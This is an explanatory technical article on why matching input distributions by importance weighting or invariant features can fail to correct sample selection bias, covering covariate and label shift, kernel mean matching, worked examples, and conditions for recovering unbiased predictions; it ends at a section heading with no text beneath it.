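# Why matching input distributions can fail to remove bias in prediction

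## Biased samples, marginals and conditionals

A predictive model learns from labelled examples, which pair an input (such as a patient's record) with a label (whether that patient has a disease). Standard methods assume that these examples are a random sample of the population the model will be used on, but often they are not. A survey collects answers only from people who choose to respond, and a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Econometricians call this problem sample selection bias. In machine learning, it is part of domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on one distribution of data and used on another.

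*Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) gives a hypothetical example that shows most of the difficulty. Someone wants to train a model to diagnose breast cancer using data from a screening programme. Most women who attend are middle-aged or older, and most were also screened within the previous three years. The sample therefore differs from the general population in age. It also contains very few women with cancer, because women who recently tested clear are at low risk, so a sixty-year-old in the sample is less likely to have the disease than a sixty-year-old outside it.

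Reweighting a sample to match the population's ages does not correct the cancer rates within each age group. In a hypothetical population, half the women are under 50 and half are over; 1% of the younger women and 3% of the older women have cancer, which makes 2% overall. In the screening sample, 80% are over 50, and earlier screening has halved the rates to 0.5% and 1.5%, which makes 1.3% overall. Giving the two age groups equal weight makes the sample match the population in age exactly, but lowers its overall cancer rate to 1.0%, further from the true 2%.

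### Two ways to split a joint distribution

In this section, the biased set is the labelled training data, and the unbiased set is a representative sample of the population. Researchers in domain adaptation call them the source and the target. The unbiased set usually has no labels because labelling is expensive. For example, getting a list of the women in a district with their ages costs much less than examining them all.

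Let X stand for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution, the frequency of every combination of the two, splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X), the marginal input distribution, is how often each input occurs, ignoring labels. P(Y|X), the conditional label distribution, is how often each label occurs among cases with a given input, which is what a predictor has to learn. In the screening case, P(X) is the spread of ages and P(Y|X) is the cancer rate at each age. The joint distribution can also be split into P(Y), the share of cases with each label, and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class. For screening, P(X|Y) describes the ages of the women with cancer and the ages of the women without it.

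Each kind of shift is named for the factor that changes between the two sets. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) differs and P(Y|X) stays the same. Under *label shift*, also called target shift or prior probability shift, P(Y) differs and P(X|Y) stays the same. Under *conditional shift*, which many papers call concept shift or a Y|X-shift, P(Y|X) differs, regardless of what else changes.

Label shift nearly always changes the conditional P(Y|X) too, even though the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, describe a single input feature that follows a bell curve around 2 in one class and an equally wide curve around −2 in the other. The classes are equally common in the training data, but the first makes up 70% of the test data. At the midpoint the two curves have the same height,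 so the feature favors neither class and the probability of the first class equals its share of the data, which is 50% in training and 70% in testing.

Knowing the direction of causation can help in guessing which factor will stay the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only when the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use label shift only when the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. The definitions above do not require a particular causal direction.

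The terms for these shifts are used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one in which P(Y|X) changes. "Conditional shift" can mean a change in P(Y|X), but *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) and *TAFFY* (2026) use it for a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays fixed. If P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, the name is generalized target shift, which *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) addresses along with the simpler cases. In practice, the two kinds of conditional shift tend to occur together because a change in P(X|Y) leads to changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X), as *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) points out. Below, conditional shift means a change in P(Y|X) unless stated otherwise.

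### The selection variable

A shift is a difference between two sets. To describe how the difference arose, let the selection variable S equal 1 if a case from the population entered the biased set and 0 if it did not. The biased set is then a draw from the population given S = 1. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, write it this way, and so do Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, where S = 1 might mean that a patient attended one particular hospital. Bayes' rule gives the label distribution that a model will find in the biased set:

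P(Y|X, S=1) = P(Y|X) × (share selected among cases with this X and this Y) / (share selected among all cases with this X)

If selection does not depend on the label among cases with the same input, the fraction is 1 and P(Y|X) does not change. Only P(X) can change, which is covariate shift. *TAFFY* deliberately produces this shift by picking a random point in the feature space and giving more weight to table rows near it, regardless of their labels.

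If selection depends on the label, the fraction selected differs from one label to the next. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out the effect when, within a group of people, selection depends only on the label. At every input, the odds of a positive label are multiplied by the chance of selection for people with a positive label divided by the chance for people with a negative one. In the invented screening figures, the cancer rate at each age is halved, which happens when women with cancer enter the sample about half as often as women of the same age without it.

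Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, classifies sample selection by what S depends on. If S depends on neither X nor Y, the selected set is a smaller random sample. Dependence on X alone gives covariate shift, and dependence on Y alone gives label shift. If S depends on both, Zadrozny argues that the right mapping cannot be learned from the selected sample unless the variables that drive selection are recorded for every case, including those left out.

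Her practical advice is therefore to include in X every variable that affects selection, even one with no direct bearing on the label. In the screening example, that means recording when each woman was last screened. Among women of the same age and screening history, attendance may carry no further information about cancer, in which case P(Y|X) is the same inside and outside the sample. But the developer then also needs screening histories for the general population. Liu and colleagues regard such knowledge as rare in medicine. For example, income and education may be available for the whole population while disability status, which also affects who gets into the data, is not. They therefore settle for an upper bound on how badly a model could perform.

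Some differences between datasets are not caused by selection. Huang and colleagues also mention tumour diagnosis from gene-expression measurements, where the distribution of readings varies because laboratories use different protocols and instruments. The definitions of shift still apply to such data, but no variable S links one dataset to the other.

### What "bias" means here

Bias in prediction is systematic error, measured on the unbiased set, that results from how the training data were selected. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes bias from random error, which can distort any one result but averages out. Tripling the screening sample would reduce the random error in its cancer rates, but the rates would still be half what they should be.

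Statisticians also use "bias" to mean something different, the gap between an estimator's average over repeated samples and the quantity it estimates. In this sense, the share of sixty-year-olds with cancer in the screening sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among sixty-year-olds who attend screening, though that is not the rate we want. Ridge regression is a biased estimator even on a perfect random sample, because it shrinks its coefficients by design.

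Unfairness between groups is a separate problem. US courts, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, ask among other things whether a decision treats someone less favourably because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. A model could have the correct rates for every group in the population and still be used to make decisions that a court would strike down. Sampling bias and unfairness overlap when a sampling process distorts one group's data more than another's, as *How to be fair?* models.

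Liu and colleagues give the Epic Sepsis Model as a real-world example. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and hospitals across the United States deployed it. Critics later found that it generalized poorly.

### The case for alignment

There are two common ways to make the inputs of the biased set look like those of the unbiased set. Reweighting leaves the inputs unchanged and counts some training examples more than others, as with the younger women above. The alternative is to learn an invariant representation. The model computes features Z from the input before it predicts, and is trained towards features whose distribution is the same in both sets. Both methods need inputs from the population but no labels, which explains much of their appeal.

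The reasoning behind both can be set out as an argument.

1. P(Y|X) is the same in the biased set and the unbiased set.
2. The sets overlap: every input that can occur in the unbiased set can also occur in the biased set.
3. The data suffice to estimate the alignment, and the fitted model responds to it.
4. If the method learns features, those features keep what the label depends on.

Therefore a predictor trained after alignment is right for the population.

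If P(Y|X) is already the same in the biased sample and the population, reweighting the sample to match the population's P(X) makes the product P(X)P(Y|X) match too. Training on the weighted sample then amounts to training on the population, so with enough data the model will be as good as the chosen kind of model can be.

If P(Y|X) is the same in both sets, a model that can represent it exactly and has plenty of examples everywhere will learn it correctly from the biased set, without alignment. Most models only approximate P(Y|X), and the sample determines where they approximate it well. Zadrozny tested this on the public Adult dataset, making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training samples narrowed as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are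 independent of one another within each class, got worse with more biased data. Alignment can help in cases like that of naive Bayes.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. If a bank turns down every applicant below some score, overlap fails, and no weighting can supply the missing repayment records. Cortes and colleagues note that exact weights would correct the bias optimally, but that in practice the weights are estimated from finite samples. A model may also be unaffected by the weights. Zadrozny's example is a support vector machine that must classify every training example correctly while leaving the widest possible gap between two classes. Making one region denser than another does not systematically move its boundary, so reweighting should not be expected to move it either. Finally, a learned representation that maps every input to the same constant has the same distribution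 in both sets but is useless for prediction.

The first premise matters most, and the available data cannot confirm it, because unlabelled inputs provide information only about P(X) in the population. Tasche (2023) notes, for the problem of estimating class proportions, that such data cannot distinguish between two joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs, so the analyst has to assume something, usually covariate shift or label shift. Huang and colleagues openly call the general problem unsolvable and adopt an unchanged P(Y|X) as their "Key Assumption 1", although the cancer rate violates this assumption in an example they give a page earlier.

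How plausible the assumption is depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts images with tables. People label a picture of a dog as a dog wherever it comes from, so in computer vision the shift is mostly in P(X). Tables tend to lack variables that affect the outcome, so the distribution of Y for the same row can differ from place to place. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of predicting who receives food stamps from household attributes. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving them. They show more generally that when an unrecorded cause of both X and Y changes between settings, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, and neither covariate shift nor label shift describes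 the result.

Changes in P(Y|X) seem to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found these changes to be the most prevalent kind, although benchmarks at the time implicitly focused on covariate shift. Five datasets don't cover all tabular data, but the finding is enough to make covariate shift a poor default assumption for it.

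If its underlying assumption is false, alignment is no longer guaranteed to remove bias, but it can still reduce error. Huang and colleagues ran some experiments in which selection depended on the label, which violated their own assumption, and their reweighting still lowered the test error. In the invented screening example, reweighting raised the error in the overall rate. Checking that the inputs match, as the ages do in the screening example, would not reveal whether reweighting had lowered the error or raised it.

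## How importance weighting corrects a biased sample

Reweighting has an exact justification when P(Y|X) is the same in the biased and unbiased sets. The aim is to find any fixed predictor's expected loss on the unbiased set using only labels from the biased set. Let ℓ(x, y) be the predictor's loss on input x with label y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let P_b and P_u be probabilities in the biased and unbiased sets.

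1. Expected loss on the unbiased set = Σ P_u(x, y) ℓ(x, y)
2. = Σ P_b(x, y) × [P_u(x, y) / P_b(x, y)] × ℓ(x, y)
3. = Σ P_b(x, y) × [P_u(x) P_u(y|x)] / [P_b(x) P_b(y|x)] × ℓ(x, y)
4. = Σ P_b(x, y) × w(x) × ℓ(x, y), where w(x) = P_u(x) / P_b(x)

Line 2 requires overlap because it divides by P_b(x, y). P_u(y|x) and P_b(y|x) are equal, so they cancel between lines 3 and 4. The remaining ratio w(x), the importance weight, depends only on the input, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. For continuous inputs, integrals and densities replace the sums and probabilities.

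Line 4 is the expected loss on the biased set with each case weighted by w(x). The average of w(x)ℓ(x, y) over the training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss in the population, and a training algorithm can minimise it instead of the unweighted average.

Suppose earlier screening had not lowered anyone's cancer rate, so 1% of the younger women and 3% of the older women in the screening sample had cancer, as in the population. Women over 50 still make up 80% of the sample, so its overall cancer rate is 2.6%. Older women get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and younger women a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 3% = 2.0%, which matches the population rate. With the halved rates of the original example, line 2 still holds but line 4 does not. A woman over 50 with cancer would then need a weight of 1.25, twice what her age implies, which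 cannot be calculated from ages alone.

### From surveys to prediction

Survey statisticians had used this correction for decades. If a survey samples one in ten households in a city and one in a hundred in the countryside, each city household stands for ten and each rural household for a hundred. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published an early estimator of this kind, which weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its selection probability. When selection depends only on the input, the importance weight is this inverse probability multiplied by a constant. Bayes' rule gives w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1|x), so an input that is half as likely to be sampled gets twice the weight. A survey designer chooses the selection probabilities, but someone with a ready-made dataset usually has to estimate them.

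Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied the idea to models that predict Y from X. The method multiplies each example's log-likelihood (the log of the probability the model gives to the observed label) by a weight, then fits the model by maximising the sum. Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, the best weight is the ratio w(x) when the model cannot represent P(Y|X) exactly, and 1 for every example (ordinary maximum likelihood) when it can. With a moderate sample, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira picked it with an information criterion, an estimate of the expected loss.

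### A straight line through a curve

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y|X). An example from Shimodaira, reused by Huang and colleagues, shows how badly a misspecified model can perform under covariate shift. In both the training and test data, the outcome is y = −x + x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while the test inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The model is a straight line.

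The curve falls between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58 and rises on either side. About 95% of the test inputs lie between these two points, but 44% of the training inputs lie to the right of them. For normally distributed inputs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the least-squares line through this curve has slope −1 + 3(μ² + σ²). The slope is 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the test inputs, so a line fitted to the training data slopes upwards when it should slope downwards. More training data would not correct this, because the fitted slope would only get closer to 0.5. On the test inputs, the mean squared distance from the curve is 0.203 for the line that best fits the training inputs and 0.004 for the line that best fits the test inputs.

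Weighting corrects this by giving a training point at x = 0 a weight of 2.75 and one at x = 1 a weight of 0.01, so the rising part of the curve has little effect on the fit. By the identity above, the weighted squared error has the same expected value as the test error for every line, and the line with slope −0.73 minimises that value. The ratio also stays small here, never exceeding 3.64.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 training and 100 test points from these distributions and repeated this 100 times. The unweighted line predicted the test data very poorly. They compared three ways of setting the weights, and their own method, kernel mean matching, had a lower average loss than either the true ratio or Shimodaira's information criterion. The estimated weights probably beat the true ones because the true ratio makes the two distributions match on average over many samples, whereas kernel mean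 matching fits the weights to the points actually drawn.

### When the model is correct

If the model is a cubic instead of a line, it needs no weights. At each x, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome there, −x + x³. A cubic can equal that average at every x, so the same cubic has the lowest expected error however the inputs are distributed or weighted. The training inputs only have to vary enough to determine the coefficients. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the same argument for maximum likelihood. At each x, the expected log-loss of any other parameters exceeds that of the true ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The weighted average of these divergences is also never negative, so the true parameters minimise the expected log-loss however the inputs are weighted.

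With a finite sample, the unweighted fit is not exactly right, and some cleverer method might get closer. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. With n training examples, the extra loss of the unweighted fit on the unbiased set is, up to constants and a logarithm, at most

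Tr(I_u I_b⁻¹) / n

Here I_b and I_u are the Fisher information matrices for the biased and unbiased inputs. They measure how fast the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_b describes how uncertain the fitted parameters are, and I_u describes how much errors in those parameters affect predictions in the population. Ge and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm.

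In their linear regression example, the d inputs are standard normal in the biased set. In the unbiased set, their mean has moved by a vector α and each has variance σ². The trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten inputs and σ = 1, moving the mean by a distance of about 3.2 doubles the bound from 10/n to 20/n. The shift therefore raises the bound even when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues' bound for the weighted fit is never lower than the one for the unweighted fit, and it also requires w(x) to have an upper limit.

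They reach the opposite conclusion for misspecified models, where the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong parameters, as the straight line does, while the weighted fit converges to the right ones. They also construct a case in which no method beats the weighted fit by more than a constant factor. That result covers only specially chosen distributions, whereas their result for correct models is general.

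How often weights are needed therefore depends on how often models are correct. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately correct, and that importance weighting should not be the automatic choice. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that very flexible models can also be misspecified. For example, a model made of smooth functions cannot represent an outcome that jumps at a threshold. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from a family that may be infinite-dimensional and penalises complicated ones. As the sample grows, the fit approaches the function in the family that is closest to the truth, as measured under the weights used in training. Training without weights therefore gives the best approximation for the biased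 set, while training with the ratio w(x) gives the best approximation for the unbiased set. These are the same function if the family contains the true one.

These positions are compatible. The more closely a family can approximate the true function, the less weights have to correct, and a large model can get close without being exactly right. However, Ge and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that, for some infinite-dimensional families, the unweighted fit is not the most efficient method even when the family contains the true function.

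Even when a model is correct, weights are still needed to estimate its accuracy in the population. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that weighting may be unnecessary for finding the best predictor but is generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of women over 50 and 2% of younger women. Its error rate is 8.4% in a sample that is 80% over 50, but 6% in a population split equally between the two age groups. The same problem affects cross-validation, in which developers choose between models by their errors on held-out training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the remedy, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out error by w(x).

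### Estimating the weights

One could find w(x) by estimating the two input densities separately and dividing, but densities are hard to estimate when there are many input variables. Also, where P_b(x) is small, a slight error in its estimate can change the ratio greatly. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

One way is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The developer pools the inputs, marks each as coming from the biased or the unbiased set, and fits a model such as logistic regression that gives π(x), the probability that an input x came from the unbiased set. Bayes' rule turns this into a weight, as *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out:

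w(x) = (n_b / n_u) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

where n_b and n_u are the numbers of inputs from each set. With 1,000 biased and 500 unbiased inputs, an input with π(x) = 0.6 gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The formula uses the probabilities themselves, so it is not enough for the classifier to put the inputs in the right order. Its probabilities must also be accurate. The 2026 paper fits the classifier on one part of the data and computes weights for another, so that no example influences its own weight.

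Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, looks for weights that make the average features of the biased set equal those of the unbiased set, without needing densities or a classifier. Let Φ(x) be a list of features of x. If Φ(x) = (x, x²), two sets with the same average features have the same mean and variance but can differ in other ways. Adding features to the list can rule out more of these differences. A kernel k(x, x′) measures similarity and equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) for some list of features, which may be infinite. It allows a computer to work with the list without writing it out. For kernels called universal, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−σ‖x − x′‖²) on a bounded region, two distributions with the same average features must be identical.

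With unlimited data, the method chooses a function β(x) that is never negative and averages 1 over the biased set, so as to minimise

‖ E_b[β(x) Φ(x)] − E_u[Φ(x)] ‖

Huang and colleagues proved that if overlap holds and the kernel is universal, the solution is the true ratio, β(x) = P_u(x) / P_b(x). The true ratio satisfies the constraints and reduces the distance to zero, its minimum. Any other solution must also reduce the distance to zero, so its reweighted distribution has the same average features as the unbiased set. Because the kernel is universal, that distribution must be P_u.

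In practice there are m biased inputs x_i and m′ unbiased inputs x′_j, and the method picks one weight β_i for each biased input. Replacing the expectations by sample averages and squaring the distance gives a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software can solve efficiently:

minimise ½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, subject to 0 ≤ β_i ≤ B and |Σβ_i − m| ≤ mε

The matrix K holds the similarities k(x_i, x_j) between biased inputs, and κ_i is m/m′ times the sum of the similarities between x_i and all the unbiased inputs. The first term penalizes large weights on training examples that resemble one another, so similar examples share the weight. The second term raises the weight of a training example that resembles many unbiased inputs. The cap B stops any single example from dominating, and the last constraint keeps the average weight within ε of 1. Huang and colleagues set B = 1,000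 and ε = (√m − 1)/√m in their tests on real data, which are loose limits. With 100 training examples, the average weight could lie between 0.1 and 1.9.

The theorem on the true ratio assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Huang and colleagues bounded the distance that remains between the average features even with the true weights. The bound is proportional to √(B²/m + 1/m′), where B is now the largest value of the true ratio, so a large ratio requires a large sample. They note that this does not guarantee that the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

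The weights do not always have to be close to the true ratio. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, studied a simpler task, estimating the average outcome in the unbiased set. With unlimited data, kernel mean matching gets this average right if either the kernel is rich enough to recover the ratio or the average outcome at each x is a function the kernel can represent exactly. In the second case, matching the average features is enough even if the weights are wrong. For instance, if the average outcome rises in a straight line with age, weights that match the average age give the right average outcome, even if the rest of the age distribution doesn't match.

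The error also falls faster under the second condition, as one over the square root of the sample sizes. If the kernel suits the outcome badly, Yu and Szepesvári's bound on the error shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the sample size, which is too slow to be useful. The choice of kernel therefore matters even among kernels that would all recover the ratio with unlimited data.

### The 2006 experiments

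Huang and colleagues tested kernel mean matching by drawing biased training samples from ordinary datasets. In most tests, selection depended only on the inputs, so covariate shift held. They compared the method with unweighted training and with training that used weights computed from the true selection probabilities, which kernel mean matching did not use.

The first dataset described 699 breast tumours, benign or malignant, by nine integer features. Each feature was used separately to bias the training sample, which included a case with probability 0.2 if the feature's value was 5 or less and 0.8 if it was higher. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the results were averages over 30 random splits of the data. Kernel mean matching had consistently lower test error than unweighted training, and did as well as or better than weighting based on the true selection probabilities.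 The same was true when selection depended on all nine features together, with cases far from the average less likely to be selected.

They then ran 23 further tests on benchmark datasets, and kernel mean matching was the most accurate method in 13. Seven of the 23 selected training cases by label. In the other 16, selection followed a bell curve along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Kernel mean matching was the most accurate in nine of those 16, tied with weighting by the true selection probabilities in three and came second to it in four. The gains over unweighted training varied widely, as these five of the 16 runs show.

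| Dataset | Error measure | Unweighted | True probabilities | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cpu-act | normalised squared error | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bank32nh | normalised squared error | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| Bank8FM | normalised squared error | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| USPS digits, 6 or 8 | share misclassified | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| German credit | share misclassified | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |

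The normalised error divides the squared error by the variance of the test outcomes, so predicting the test average for every case would score 1. Kernel mean matching scored above 1 in four of the eight regression runs with selection on inputs. Its relative gain on cpu-act was large, but the resulting model was still not very useful. In the German credit run, the improvement was smaller than the reported spread of 0.004.

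Huang and colleagues used rather wide kernels, which favour smooth functions, in both the weighting and the prediction. In a book chapter on the same method, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) report that it helps most, and most consistently, when the learning algorithm produces a simpler model than the data might suggest. Shimodaira's theory predicts this, since the models that need weights are those that are too simple.

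### What researchers use now

Kernel mean matching is now one of several standard ways to estimate the ratio. Others use classifiers or fit the ratio directly, by least squares or by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence. More recent work is mostly about how strongly to apply the weights, because a few very large ones can make a fit unstable. A common remedy is to truncate the weights, which caps each one at some limit. Another is to raise them to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting.

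Some methods use the unlabelled inputs without weighting the training examples. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, an October 2026 paper, describes one such method by Wang. It gives provisional labels to inputs from the unbiased set and uses them to choose how strongly to penalise complexity in kernel ridge regression. With that choice, the error is close to the lowest that any method can guarantee.

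Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid choosing a single λ. They fit a linear regression at each of a range of values and average the fits, using the unlabelled inputs to decide how much each fit counts. They tested this on US birth records, predicting babies' weights in 2024 from 50 to 200 labelled births in 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled ones in 2024. For each method, they measured how far its squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same run. With 50 labelled births, the average excess was 0.0103 kg² for their method, 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0142 for full weighting. Full weighting was also worse than no weighting at the three larger sample sizes, although the gap had almost closed by 200 births. Unstable importance weights are not the only possible explanation, because the relation between the inputs and birth weight may have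 changed over those eight years.

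## When selection depends on the label

Importance weighting corrects a biased sample if P(Y|X) is the same in the sample and the population. Selection that depends on the label changes P(Y|X), and weights computed from inputs cannot correct that change.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict back pain from age, using a survey that asks people in Town A whether they have back pain. Half the town is under 50 (X = 0) and half is over 50 (X = 1). Back pain (Y = 1) affects 30% of the younger group and 60% of the older group. At any age, people with back pain answer the survey with probability 0.9, because they take more interest in it, and people without back pain answer with probability 0.3.

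If the town has 1,000 people, 150 of the 500 younger people have back pain. On average, 135 of those 150 answer, as do 105 of the 350 without back pain, so the rate among younger respondents is 135/240 = 0.5625. In the older group, 270 of the 300 people with back pain answer, as do 60 of the 200 without it, so the rate is 270/330 = 0.818.

The respondents are also slightly older than the town as a whole, with 330 over 50 and 240 under. Weighting younger respondents by 1.19 and older ones by 0.86 makes the age distribution match the town's exactly. But each weight applies equally to people with and without back pain, so the rate of back pain stays at 0.5625 in the younger group and 0.818 in the older one. The overall rate drops only from 0.711 to 0.690, while the true rate is 0.45.

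Both rates are above one half, so a model trained on these data predicts back pain for everyone, with or without the weights. It is wrong for the 55% of the town who don't have back pain. The best possible predictor, which predicts back pain only for people over 50, is wrong for 35% of the town. A developer who tested both predictors on the weighted survey data would choose the worse one, because its weighted error is 31%, compared with 37% for the better one.

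### Another town with the same data

More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. In Town B, 56.25% of younger people and 81.8% of older people really have back pain. The probability that someone answers the survey depends only on age, and is 0.48 for younger people and 0.66 for older people. The table gives the expected numbers in each town, rounded to whole people.

| Group | Town A | Town B | Respondents in either town |
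|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, back pain | 150 | 281 | 135 |
| Under 50, no back pain | 350 | 219 | 105 |
| Over 50, back pain | 300 | 409 | 270 |
| Over 50, no back pain | 200 | 91 | 60 |

The labelled samples have the same distribution in both towns, and so do the unlabelled ages. An algorithm that uses only these data must therefore treat the towns alike. For younger people, the better prediction is "no back pain" in Town A and "back pain" in Town B, so no such algorithm can make the better prediction in both.

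Choosing at random does not solve this problem. If an algorithm predicts back pain for younger people with probability q, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by 0.2q in Town A and by 0.0625(1 − q) in Town B. The best compromise is q ≈ 0.24, which leaves the error about 4.8 percentage points above the lowest possible in each town, however large the samples are.

Importance weighting assumes that the data come from a place like Town B, where selection depends only on X and weighting gives exactly the right rates. Any biased sample that satisfies overlap could have come from such a place. To construct one, take the sample's P(Y|X) as the population's, and choose a selection rate for each X that produces the observed inputs. Covariate shift therefore fits any such sample perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that covariate shift holds.

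Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem in which the missing items are the labels of people who did not answer. Labels are "missing at random" if, among cases with the same recorded inputs, the chance that a label is missing does not depend on the label. Zadrozny notes that this is the same condition as selection on X alone. Despite the name, the chance that a label is missing may vary greatly with X. In Town A, the labels are missing not at random. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved the result stated in their title, *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. The counterpart fits the observed data equally well but can give different predictions for the missing values.

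Response rates can narrow the possible rates of back pain. If the developer knows that 260 younger people did not answer, anywhere from 0 to 260 of them could have back pain, so the rate among all younger people is between 0.27 and 0.79. For older people, the same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.88. Predicting back pain for older people is therefore right however selection worked, because their whole range is above 0.5. The range for younger people includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the right prediction for them remains unknown.

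Hein (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, derived these limits for classification in general. They can determine a prediction only at inputs where more than half the cases were selected. They also require the selection rates. A bank has these if it keeps the applications it refused, but a medical trial lacks them if it keeps no record of the patients who declined. Hein also pointed out that importance weighting gives the largest weights to inputs with the lowest selection rates, where the sampled labels are least informative about the population.

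### When the biased set is enough

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) showed when selected data alone determine P(Y|X). The analyst draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, including arrows into the selection indicator S from whatever affects selection. P(Y|X) is recoverable if and only if the graph implies that Y is independent of S given X, in which case the sample's P(Y|X) needs no correction.

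When this condition fails, there are always two populations that fit the graph and produce the same selected data but have different P(Y|X). The smallest graph where it fails has an arrow from X to Y and another from Y to S. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this case by setting every value of P(X) and P(Y|X) to one half and selecting the two labels with different probabilities, α and β. The share of the first label in the sample is then α/(α + β). If α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, this share is 0.75, and the sample is indistinguishable from a representative sample of a population where the true share is 0.75.

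The condition can fail even if nobody selects on the label directly, because an unrecorded cause may affect both the label and selection. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) gives Wikipedia biographies as an example. Gender does not depend on year of birth, but access to the resources needed to become well known has depended on both, so gender and birth year are related among the people Wikipedia covers. McMilin gave two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), sentences with the pronoun left blank, such as one about someone being a teenager in 1953. The models' probabilities for male and female pronouns changed with the year in the sentence. Selection into the training text would explain this, but the test does not rule out other causes, such as what people wrote about in each period.

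Selection can bias predictions even when it depends on something that has no effect on the label. Suppose people are more likely to take a training course (X) if they are motivated or live near the training centre, and motivation also helps them find a job (Y). A survey then reaches mainly people who live near the centre, regardless of their motivation or employment. Participants who travel a long way to the course tend to be highly motivated, so those who live nearby are less motivated on average than participants as a whole. The survey therefore underestimates the share of participants who find jobs. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph of this form as an example in which P(Y|X) is not recoverable.

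Extra variables can restore recoverability. Suppose a set of variables C, measured in both the biased study and the population, makes Y independent of S once X and C are known. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, C=c, S=1) × P(C=c|X)

The first factor comes from the biased study and the second from the population data. In the screening example from the first section, 3% of women over 50 had cancer, but only 1.5% of those in the sample did. Suppose half the women over 50 had a recent screening, and the cancer rate is 1% among those women and 5% among the others. If 87.5% of the women over 50 in the sample had a recent screening, the cancer rate for that age group in the sample is 1.5%. Weighting the 1% and 5% rates equally, as in the population, gives the correct 3%. The final model can still use age alone, since the formula averages over screening history.

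C can omit some causes of selection as long as it leaves no connection between S and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such a set is sufficient when outside data are available, but they did not prove that it is necessary.

### Why weighting helped in 2006

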